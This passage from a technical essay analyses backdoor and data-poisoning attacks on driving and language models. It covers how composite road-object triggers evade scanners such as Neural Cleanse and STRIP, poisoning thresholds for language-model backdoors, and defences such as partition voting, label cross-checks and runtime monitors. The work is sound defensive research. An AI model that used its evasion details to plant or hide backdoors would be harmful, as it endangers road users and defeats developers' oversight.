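The effect of the poisoned clips depends on how often they appear in training. If the developer returns the 20,000 clips to the full collection and uses every clip once, the poisoning rate is still 0.001%. If the mined clips make up half of the examples shown to the model, the rate is 0.2%.

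The selection rule also affects which clean clips the model is trained on. Huang and colleagues kept a clip only if the unusual element made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes, which is a sensible way to find instructive scenes. However, a poisoned clip in which the car swerves at an odd arrangement of cones would meet the rule, while a clean clip in which a car drives normally past the same cones would not. The rule could therefore remove the examples that contradict the backdoor. If the backdoor instead makes the car continue when it should give way, the rule would tend to remove the poisoned clips and keep the clean ones, because only in the clean ones does the car change its behaviour.

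Other mining methods may overlook a composite trigger. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that lists the elements in each scene and scores each one's rarity by how often it appears. The researchers used it to choose 1,000 scenes for testing models, but a developer could choose training clips the same way. A scene made of common objects in a rare arrangement might score low, and its poisoned clips would stay mixed in with the many routine ones, where nobody is likely to look at them.

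Mining does help defence in one way, because it leaves a set small enough for people to check. They can review 20,000 clips but not 10 million, and the (smaller) mined set is also where poisoned clips are most concentrated.

### Whether the number or the share matters

The driving experiments did not show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. To distinguish these possibilities, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

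The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which suggests that the share of poisoned text was not decisive. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

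The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies between tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to plant one in a language model that operates software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

Results for images are more mixed. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes attacks on models that learn to match pictures with text. An attack with 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 examples, the attack worked in datasets of up to 1 million but weakened at 2 and 3 million, as the extra clean data diluted the poisoned examples.

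Poisoning rates from different experiments are hard to compare because the success of an attack can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, even at the same poisoning rate, according to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). The balance of the data may also matter, and driving data are spread very unevenly across categories. *RPP* (2026) reports that a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough for a success rate above 95% in image collections where some categories were far larger than others.

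The language results carry over to driving only in part. A trigger phrase can be a string of characters that almost never appears in ordinary text, so extra clean text rarely shows the model the correct response to it. Road scenes do occur, and clean footage of the trigger scene contradicts the poisoned clips. In a collection of 10 million clips with 100 poisoned ones, the effect depends on how common the scene is:

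| How often the trigger scene occurs naturally | Clean clips of the scene | Poisoned share of all clips of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 clips | 2,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 clips | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million clips | 1 | 99% |

More data would probably dilute a backdoor only if it included more examples of the trigger scene handled correctly. Such examples in ordinary traffic seem to have weakened Messaoud and colleagues' position trigger.

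No driving experiment described here has tested this by varying the number of poisoned clips and the amount of clean data separately. Souly and colleagues also planted only simple responses and left open whether complicated ones need more poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for driving models. But developers can't assume that a very large dataset protects them, especially against a trigger that rarely occurs.

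### Provenance and second labels

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed or labelled it. Digital signatures can make this record hard to forge. The car uses a secret key to compute a code from each recording. If anyone edits the recording, the code no longer matches. Annotators can sign their labels in the same way.

Digital signatures catch edits by people without a signing key, such as someone who breaks into the storage system and redraws lane boundaries. They don't catch a scene staged in front of the camera or a false label from an annotator with a valid key. A signature on a public dataset or downloaded model shows only that the developer received the version the publisher released.

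A record of who handled each clip is most useful after somebody finds a bad one. The developer can look up everything the same person or supplier handled, check it, and retrain without it if necessary. The record also provides some of the evidence needed to tell sabotage from error.

Curators can test the content directly by having a second annotator label a clip without seeing the first label. If one annotator marks a lane as bending left and the other marks it as straight, somebody should look at the clip. In the dataset built by Huang and colleagues, one expert checked the machine-generated account of each driving decision and another audited the result. The experts agreed with the original account 84.7% of the time.

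That leaves a lot of honest disagreement. At the same rate, 20,000 labels would produce about 3,000 disputes, and 80 poisoned labels would be easy to miss among them. The developer could still remove the poison by correcting each disputed label, without realising there had been an attack.

Checking only a sample is much weaker. If the developer relabels a random 5% of the 20,000 clips, the chance of including at least one of the 80 poisoned ones is

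1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

But the sample would contain only about four of the 80 poisoned examples on average, and the other 76 would stay in the training data. Four wrong labels look like ordinary mistakes unless somebody notices that they all involve the same scene.

Labeling images a second time also fails to catch poisoned examples whose labels look correct, such as Han and colleagues' images, whose content changed when the training software shrank them. An annotator who saw the full-size picture would confirm the label. Showing annotators the image at the size the model receives would expose this particular trick.

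### Checking labels against other records

A driving clip contains several records of the same event, which makes it harder to falsify than a single photograph. If a lane is labeled as bending left, the developer can check the label against the stored map and the path the human driver took. Objects in the camera image should also appear in the lidar data. Huang and colleagues matched the two by calculating where each lidar object would appear in the image, and left out uncertain matches.

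These checks could catch many of the poisoned examples described earlier. Han and colleagues' false lane labels pointed well away from the true lane. The rider in *BadDreamer* existed only in edited camera frames, so lidar would have shown empty space where the rider appeared. The rider also vanished suddenly when the original recording resumed, which a check on whether objects move continuously should also have caught.

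If an attacker changes only a car's recorded steering, as a dishonest annotator might, the steering data may show a sharp left turn while the car's later positions continue straight ahead. Chen and colleagues did not test whether comparing the two would expose their poisoned data.

An event staged on a real road passes all these checks. If somebody places cones beside the road and drives badly around them, the camera, lidar and recorded path will agree. Huang and colleagues based their labels for driving decisions on the path the car took, and they warn that the labels explain what the car did, which was not necessarily the best choice. Such a label might give a plausible reason for a planted manoeuvre.

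Somebody therefore has to judge whether the manoeuvre was safe. Xu and colleagues had experts make similar judgements for Waymo's public dataset, scoring three possible paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each clip, and released the scores for testing models. A developer could also have experts score the recorded paths in its rare training clips, though this would cost far more than an automatic comparison.

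Curation will also produce false alarms, most often in the scenes that matter. At roadworks, the stored map is often wrong and a good driver may have to cross a painted line. A developer who automatically rejected every clip that conflicted with the map would throw away some of the best examples of how to drive through roadworks.

### Reviewing similar scenes together

Eighty clips of cars swerving at the same arrangement of cones are much more suspicious together than one at a time. A developer can find such groups by using a trained model to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then grouping the clips whose numbers are close. A reviewer who sees a whole group can ask why one kind of scene keeps leading to the same odd manoeuvre, and whether all the clips came from one supplier.

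This works only if the software groups clips by the arrangement that acts as the trigger. It might instead sort them by weather or road type, which would scatter the 80 poisoned clips across many groups. That could easily happen with clips like those in *BadDreamer*, where the rider appeared in varied driving conditions. Broad categories aren't enough either. Waymo's project used 11, which would put an average of about 1,800 clips in each category for a set of 20,000.

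Yao and colleagues describe an earlier method that groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the trained model. A poisoned image labelled as a stop sign may cause different activity from a real stop sign, even though the model gives both the same answer, and so end up in a separate group. The method needs the full training set, including the poisoned examples, so it suits a developer better than someone who has only bought the finished model.

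Influence estimates approach the problem from the other end. They start from a particular output, such as a swerve, and ask which training clips contributed most to it. For one clip z and one scene s,

influence of z on s = output for s after training with z − output for s after training without z

Retraining the model once for every clip would take far too much computation, so developers have to estimate each clip's effect on the model from gradients, which measure how each example changes the model's parameters during training. These estimates can be poor for large networks.

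This method could be very helpful after an incident, when the developer has a recording of the failure. It's much less useful beforehand, when nobody knows which scene to investigate. Repetition can also hide the cause. If 80 clips train the same response, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may appear harmless. The developer therefore has to estimate the influence of whole groups of clips, which is another reason to group them first.

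### Adding scenes that contradict the backdoor

A developer can also weaken a planted link without finding the poisoned clips, by adding correctly labelled examples of the same scene. Suppose the data contain 80 poisoned clips in which the car moves three metres to the left at a certain arrangement, and the developer adds 320 in which it correctly stays in the middle of its lane. If the model can't tell the two sets apart and training minimises the squared error, the best single prediction is the average:

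(80 × 3 + 320 × 0) / 400 = 0.6 metres

The car would drift instead of leaving its lane. If training minimises the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is zero, so the car does not swerve. A model that predicts several possible paths might give the dangerous one a probability of 20%.

The calculation fails if the model can distinguish the poisoned clips from the others. Lin and colleagues' network learned to react to the straight edge where two photographs met, and a driving model might similarly learn to react to traces of image editing. The backdoor would then work on edited images but probably not on a real road.

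The added scenes must contain the whole combination, because scenes that contain only part of it can instead make the trigger more precise. In a language-model experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse an equal number that didn't. The backdoor still worked. The tests for *SilentCall* included 36 backdoored models trained on at least as much clean data as poisoned data. In 31 of them, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. The clean data had mainly made the backdoor less likely to activate when the trigger was absent.

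Knowing which combination to add is difficult. A developer can start with rare combinations that always appear in its data with the same unusual manoeuvre, then film or simulate more scenes that contain them. This would also help with accidental triggers such as the snowplough's amber light, so it is useful even if nobody has attacked the data.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The measures so far make an attack less likely to succeed but don't guarantee that it will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method that does give a guarantee, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common answer.

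*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that the division uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each example and its label into a number. That number determines which part the example goes to. An example that an attacker inserts ends up in one part, so it can affect only one model and change only one vote.

Suppose 250 models look at a scene. For 180 of them the answer is "continue", for 50 it is "turn left", and the other 20 give other answers. An attacker who changes a vote from "continue" to "turn left" reduces the lead of 130 by two. The number of changed votes that the result can withstand is therefore about

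(180 − 50) / 2 = 65

Changing 65 votes produces a tie at 115 each, so the exact limit depends on how the system breaks ties. The guarantee covers about 65 inserted or deleted examples. It covers only 32 altered examples, about half as many, because altering an example amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, and the two versions may go to different parts. Levine and Feizi designed another version for attackers who change only labels. Each changed label then affects only one vote, so the limit is again about 65.

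According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided the trigger works only because of the poisoned data. If an odd arrangement of cones would also confuse models trained on clean data, those models may vote for the wrong answer even without poisoning.

The 80 poisoned clips in the mining example exceed the limit of 65, but voting might still block the backdoor. If the clips were spread at random over 250 parts, about 69 parts would receive any, and most of those would receive only one. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a backdoor, one or two clips probably wouldn't be enough. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single clip is enough to control a model completely.

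Guarantees are weaker for more realistic images. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples when the task was reading handwritten digits. The figure fell to nine for small colour photographs of ordinary things, and video of a city street is much harder than either.

Dividing the data weakens the guarantee most in rare scenes, where a backdoor is most likely to go unnoticed. If a fleet has recorded 100 clips of some unusual junction, about two-thirds of the 250 models will have been trained on none of them. Their predictions will vary, so the winning prediction will have a smaller lead and the guarantee will be weaker.

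Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. A driving model usually produces a path or a steering angle, and two models that steer 2.0° and 2.1° to the left agree for practical purposes without giving the same answer. Averaging the answers is dangerous because if half the models go around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. The developer can sort the answers into a short list of manoeuvres and vote on those, but then other software has to turn the winning manoeuvre into an exact path.

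*COPA* (2022) applies voting on a list of actions to offline reinforcement learning. It assigns each recorded drive to one part of the data, trains a separate driving policy on each part, and calculates how much poisoning the chosen action can withstand at each step. The method suits decisions such as whether to change lanes better than fine steering control.

Training 250 models, each on a small part of the data, needn't take much more compute than training one on all of it. But running all 250 in a car would take a great deal of compute, and even one of Waymo's largest models is too slow to use on the road. A developer could instead have the models vote in a data centre and flag training clips whose labels disagree with the majority.

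The guarantee also fails if all 250 models start from the same pretrained model, because a backdoor in that model could affect every vote even if the developer divided its own data carefully.

### Two defences during training

Chen and colleagues tested two defences against their backdoor in simulated driving. The first, smoothing, evens out the recorded movements in the training data to try to remove the pattern the attacker planted. The second, DP-SGD, limits how strongly any one example can change the model's parameters during training and adds random noise, so that a few poisoned examples should have less effect.

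The table shows the share of runs with the trigger in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. The ranges cover the three maps.

| Planted response | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 1.00 | 0.21–0.31 | 1.00 |
| Sudden left turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Smoothing worked fairly well against sudden braking. An untampered model also failed in about a fifth of runs on the two harder maps, so many of the remaining failures there may have been ordinary driving errors. Against the left turn, smoothing let the car get a little further before it failed. The researchers suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that smoothing doesn't disrupt.

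They think DP-SGD failed because the poisoned examples didn't cause unusually large parameter updates. They had poisoned 10% of the data, so the model could learn the response from many updates of ordinary size. The defence might do better against a handful of poisoned clips, but it would also limit what the model learns from a handful of genuine clips of a rare scene.

The comparison covers only runs with the trigger, so it doesn't show whether either defence made ordinary driving worse. Smoothing could plausibly do so, since a sudden swerve around a child closely resembles the movements it removes. A test with braking alone would also have made smoothing look like a good solution, so a developer shouldn't judge a defence by one planted response.

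### The cost of deleting unusual scenes

The simplest way to remove suspicious data is to delete whatever looks unlike the rest. In driving, this would remove the clips of overturned lorries, strange roadworks and police officers directing traffic that developers work hard to collect. If a developer deleted all 20,000 of its rare clips to get rid of 80 poisoned ones, it would lose 249 genuine clips for each poisoned one.

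A better detector reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose one flags 90% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones:

| Clips in the mined set | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 72 |
| Genuine | 19,920 | 996 |

About 93% of the 1,068 flagged clips are genuine. Deleting all the flagged clips would remove a twentieth of the developer's rare scenes and still leave eight poisoned clips in the data. People could instead review the flagged clips in a few days. But the same detector would flag about 500,000 clips if it were run on the full collection of 10 million.

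Some detectors have guarantees that may not cover triggers that are ordinary objects. *RPP* guarantees that it will detect a poisoned image if the trigger changes the picture by more than a calculated amount. A photograph of real cones in a lane isn't an altered version of another picture, so there is no change to measure. The paper also suggests that defences are unnecessary when an attack succeeds less than half the time. That may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but a car that swerves in 40% of the scenes with a trigger is unsafe.

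Correcting the labels is usually better than deleting the clips. If the scene is real and only the label is false, an expert can replace the label with a safe path. The model can then learn the right response to the exact combination the attacker chose, which helps counteract any poisoned clips that the review missed. The developer should remove clips with edited images from the training set, because the model could learn to recognise the editing, but should keep them as evidence.

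## Searching a trained model for a hidden trigger

Curation will miss some poisoned clips, and a downloaded model may come with no training data to check. In both cases the developer can still examine the trained model. Most inspection methods come from research on image classifiers with stickers as triggers, and each depends on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves. Nearly all of these assumptions are less likely to hold when the trigger is made of ordinary road objects.

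### Reconstructing a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) works backwards from the model's answers. For each class t, the inspector searches for a mask m, which marks part of the image, and a pattern p to paint there. The search minimises

L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the model assigns the painted images to class t. The second is small when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

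The search produces one patch for each class. Suppose a model recognises 43 kinds of sign, and 42 of the patches cover about 100 pixels each. If the patch for "speed limit" covers only 12 pixels, a tiny change can make the model classify almost any sign as a speed limit, and the inspector should suspect a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse works only if the planted trigger, such as a sticker, is much smaller than the natural features that produce the same answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of antlers, which can make a model without a backdoor classify almost any picture as a deer. But a person under an umbrella may take up as much of the image as antlers do, so the patch for the planted class wouldn't be unusually small.

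Lin and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and a second scanner, ABS, on their composite backdoors, and neither found any of them. ABS raises the activity of neurons inside the model to see whether this forces a particular answer. It looks for neurons that ordinary features barely activate, whereas a composite trigger uses neurons that already recognise people and umbrellas.

Han and colleagues concluded that Neural Cleanse did not apply to their lane detection models, because a lane detector has no classes to search through. A developer could look instead for the smallest patch that moves the detected lane by a metre. But even a lane detector without a backdoor should respond to a painted white line, and a planner without one should swerve for a picture of a pedestrian. The developer would find many effective patches and have no other classes to compare them with. A patch in a single image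 also can't reproduce a trigger such as two cars passing at the same moment.

### Blending images to see whether the answer changes

STRIP, a 2019 method, checks each input while the model is in use. The monitor blends the incoming picture with a series of clean pictures, one at a time, and records the model's class probabilities for each blend. It then averages the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. A completely certain answer has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1.

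When the monitor blends an image of an ordinary stop sign with other pictures, the model usually gives uncertain and varied answers. If a sticker on the sign activates a backdoor, the model may keep giving the attacker's answer with confidence, whatever the monitor blends in. The monitor therefore flags images for which the model's answers have unusually low entropy.

The monitor can detect a trigger only if the trigger still determines the model's answer after the picture is blended with another. A sticker can do this, but a composite trigger depends on several objects and their positions, and blending in another street scene may hide one of the cones or add a third. The backdoor would then fail to activate in many of the blends, so the answers would vary as they do for a clean picture and the monitor would miss the trigger.

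Han and colleagues ruled out STRIP for the same reason as Neural Cleanse. A developer could replace class entropy with a measure of how much the predicted path varies. But on a straight road, a model without a backdoor may predict nearly the same path for every blended image, which would cause false alarms. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* that STRIP missed multi-part triggers in models that control robots, and that a check on the distribution of the robot's actions caught them in one model but not in another.

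### Separating poisoned examples by internal activity

Activation clustering checks training data by grouping examples according to the activity they cause inside the trained model. It splits the examples that share a label into two groups, and a small, distinct group is suspicious.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry (2018), gives each example a score instead. If r(x) is the list of activity values for example x, r̄ is the average list for that label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most, then

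score of x = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)².

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Both methods need the poisoned examples to differ from the clean ones more than the clean ones differ among themselves. That is plausible for a set of stop signs where some have a yellow square. Driving clips vary far more, and their direction of greatest variation could easily be the difference between day and night. Eighty poisoned clips among 20,000 might barely change that direction.

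The developer would also need a substitute for class labels, such as "moves left" or "stays in lane". Within "moves left", honest clips of cars going around an overturned lorry would probably form a small, distinct group too. When the trigger consists of cones, poisoned clips also activate the neurons that respond to cones in honest clips, which makes the poisoned clips harder to separate from the honest ones.

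### Pruning idle neurons

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The developer runs clean data through the model, removes the neurons with the lowest average activity, and retrains what remains on clean data. The idea is that neurons that are inactive on clean data may serve the backdoor.

Han and colleagues tried this on SCNN, one of their four lane detectors. They removed neurons 50 at a time from a layer of 1,024 and measured accuracy with and without the cones in view.

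| Neurons removed | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 70.3% |
| 300 | 88.2% | 67.1% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

Pruning lowered accuracy with the cones in view, which should have risen towards 94% if the backdoor had been removed. The gap between the two columns narrowed only because the model got worse at finding lanes in general. The same happened with the backdoor planted through correctly labelled images, where removing 400 neurons cut clean accuracy from 87.9% to 59.2%.

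A likely explanation is that the neurons involved in the backdoor also help the model recognise ordinary roads, so they are never inactive. But the experiment covers one layer of one model, and the detailed account doesn't mention the retraining that should follow pruning. Retraining on clean images might have recovered some of the lost accuracy and weakened the backdoor, so the table is better evidence against pruning alone than against the full method.

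### Results from the TrojAI programme

Scanners have done much better against the backdoors they were built to detect. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to develop such scanners. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Test teams, including one at NIST, trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell the two apart. The final tests used models that the research teams had not seen.

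The main score was the AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A scanner that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect scanner scores 1. The table shows the best AUC listed for some of the rounds.

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
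| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores come mainly from trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse uses. They cover only the rounds in which the approach worked acceptably, which was more than half, so they make it look better than it was overall. Results also varied between teams. In one round for image classifiers, the three listed teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

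The object detector results matter most for driving. A scanner called ODSCAN first picks pairs of object classes that an attacker might have linked, then searches for a patch that makes the model mistake one for the other. It concentrates on the parts of the image where the model is becoming more confident in the wrong class. This takes a few hundred seconds per model, whereas older scanners needed about 50 hours. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN correctly classified 94% as backdoored or clean, compared with 61% for adapted versions of older scanners.

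The team searched only for patches because it considered other triggers difficult to produce in the physical world, though an umbrella held overhead or two traffic cones would be easy to produce. Reese and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and works poorly when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

The programme's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters. It doesn't require searching for the trigger, but the scanner usually has to learn from a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. A developer of self-driving systems would have to train many comparable models and guess what kind of backdoor to put in some of them. The approach also worked much better on small models than on large ones.

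A related method scanned agents trained by reinforcement learning to cross a simulated world without stepping into lava. It measured how strongly small changes in what an agent observed affected its choice of action. The AUC was at least 0.98, even in a new version of the world for which the researchers had not adjusted the scanner. These agents are closer to a model that chooses manoeuvres, but their world is far simpler than a street, and the scanner again had to learn from known examples.

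### Weak triggers and false alarms

Scanners with high scores may do worse on backdoors that work only some of the time. In the language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four best scanners, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Weaker triggers mattered much less in a question-answering round, where they lowered AUC by a median of under 0.05. Trigger reliability could matter a great deal in driving, since a real traffic cone activated one lane backdoor in only 57% of photographs.

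The mix of models in the tests also makes scanners look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a scanner is right 94% of the time about both clean and backdoored models, and a company scans 1,000 models of which one has a backdoor. It will probably catch that one, but it will also flag about 60 clean models:

999 × 0.06 ≈ 60

Some of these false alarms would point to real faults. TrojAI researchers found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", such as an association between cows and grass. The snowplough's amber light is the same sort of accidental trigger. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to separate planted triggers from accidental ones by checking whether a reconstructed trigger merely reproduces the normal differences between two classes. It made several scanners more accurate, in one case by up to 41%. A safety engineer would want to see the accidental triggers too, since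 a car that relies on one could still crash.

### Triggers with several parts

TIJO is one of two TrojAI methods that offer some hope against composite triggers. It deals with models that answer questions about images and have a backdoor that needs both a visual trigger and certain words. Neither part has any effect without the other, so TIJO has to search for both together. It looks for the visual part among the features that the model extracts from each detected object, because searching the raw pixels proved too difficult. The detection AUC rose from 0.6 to 0.92.

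BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the sentence a backdoored model was trained to output instead of the trigger. That training creates strong links between the sentence's words, which can be detected without the trigger. The scanner tries each possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across 125 language models, including many whose trigger had two separate parts, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. Methods that searched for the trigger averaged 0.61.

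If a similar method worked in driving, the complexity of the scene would matter less, because the inspector would be looking for the planted manoeuvre. The method might carry over most easily to models that produce actions as a series of discrete symbols. But a planted sentence is usually odd output for a language model, while a planted manoeuvre could be an ordinary left turn, which every driving model has to be able to do well.

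### Repairing a suspect model

A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and they warn that some of the backdoor may survive a repair.

The best repair result related to driving comes from PSMA, a method tested on networks that classify street signs. PSMA compares a network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects activity that looks wrong. With this method, the attack worked on 7% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was at least 96%. Simple pruning left the attack working on 24% of triggered images and reduced accuracy on clean images to 71% in backdoored networks and 51% in networks without a backdoor.

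PSMA learned to make these corrections from 288 networks, half of which had known backdoors triggered by patches. When the reference images came from a different source, attacks succeeded 29% of the time. An unusual arrangement of cones would differ much more from what PSMA had learned to correct.

### Alarms while a model is acting

Recent research has moved to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Like an end-to-end driving model, they do not output a simple class label that can be inspected. The experiments use robot arms, mostly in simulation.

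*TrustVLA* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for signs of a backdoor during each task and tries to counteract it. Against an attack called BadVLA, which typically uses a visual patch, the monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean ones. The attack succeeded almost every time without the monitor, but in only 0.6% to 9.5% of runs with it, depending on the group of tasks. In one group, the monitor detected every triggered run but could not always restore normal behaviour.

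No false alarms in 2,000 runs is a very good result, but a robotaxi fleet would need stronger evidence. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a fleet that makes half a million trips a week could have 750 false alarms each week, and possibly more, because a taxi trip lasts longer than a typical robot task.

An alarm must also come early enough. *TMT* (2026), which studies detection in tasks new to the monitor, measures the delay between when the trigger appears and the first alarm. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for each second of delay. The average delay leaves out triggered runs with no alarm, so a monitor could have a short average delay and still miss many attacks.

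Filtering the inputs has worked less well. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several filters against a trigger that combined an object with a phrase. The attack succeeded 75% of the time with no filter, 76% when the filter added noise to the images, and 55% when a language model screened the instructions. Only one filter, a protective text placed before each instruction, stopped the attack completely, but it also made the robot fail every ordinary task.

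### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test that finishes in a realistic time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

Their first construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The attacker adds a check to the model for a digital signature made with a secret key. To change the model's answer, the attacker alters an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

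An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction is hidden from such an inspector too, but only in certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the network in the normal way. In the main version, detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

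The theorem shows that no scanner can guarantee to catch every backdoor. It doesn't show that every poisoned driving model is undetectable, for three reasons:

- The attacker has to control the training or modify the finished model. An annotator who mislabels clips cannot choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check.
- The proof against an inspector with full access covers particular simple networks. Nobody has shown that ordinary training on poisoned road scenes hides a backdoor equally well.
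- The trigger is a precise numerical change that depends on a secret key. A camera would probably blur it, and it is nothing like an arrangement of cones.

The last difference matters for testing. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. Twenty scene features that are each present or absent give about a million combinations, which a simulator could work through. Real scenes also vary in position and timing, so there are far more of them, but a tester can still find a dangerous one by chance without knowing a secret.

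### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 theorem to explain why TrojAI turned towards repair, since a developer may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible.

The simplest illustration is a task whose correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A user who wants the answer for x doesn't give x to the model. Instead, the user picks a random r, asks for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts:

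f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Even if x contains the trigger, neither question is likely to contain it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can reduce this error by repeating the process with other values of r and taking the median.

The method relies on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. The paper extends the method to polynomial rules and some other functions with a suitable mathematical structure. Driving has no known structure of this kind. For example, adding random numbers to a picture of a junction does not produce a picture of another junction whose correct manoeuvre reveals the answer for the first.

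*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines more generally when defence is possible. It describes a game in which the attacker changes a function's output at a trigger but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. This is a significant restriction, because someone planning an attack on a car would choose the scene deliberately.

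Under this condition, the defender can succeed if functions of that type are easy to learn from examples. The defender uses the suspect function to label a set of random inputs, trains a new function on them, and compares the two functions' outputs on the input being checked. The random set almost certainly leaves out the trigger, so the new function doesn't learn the backdoor. But for programs in general, Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defence is impossible if a strong form of code scrambling exists. Large neural networks may be closer to general programs than to functions that are easy to learn.

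TrojAI researchers used a similar idea in one of their most successful methods for inspecting a model when little data is available. They trained several student models to imitate the suspect one and looked for statistical differences between them. Developers of self-driving systems could try this, since Waymo already trains small models to reproduce the behaviour of large ones.

Rare scenes are again the difficulty. If the trigger scene occurs in one of every 100,000 clips, the student's million training clips will include about ten examples, and the student may learn the backdoor too. Leaving out all rare scenes would prevent this, but the student would then handle most of them badly. Its outputs would differ from the original model's at overturned lorries and strange roadworks, and the developer would still have to work out which model was wrong.

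## Testing rare combinations in simulation and on the road

A developer who cannot find a trigger inside a model can still run the model through as many scenes as possible and watch what it does. The simplest way is to drive on public roads and count the miles. This works well for finding common faults but badly for finding faults that appear only in rare scenes, and the mileage can be seriously misleading when someone can set up the rare scene on purpose.

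### What a clean driving record shows

Suppose a failure has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of p is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a car handles 1,000 independent test scenes without a failure, its true failure rate in such scenes is below 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

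Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If we treat each mile as a trial, and a dangerous response had never occurred in all that driving, its rate would probably be below one in 90 million miles.

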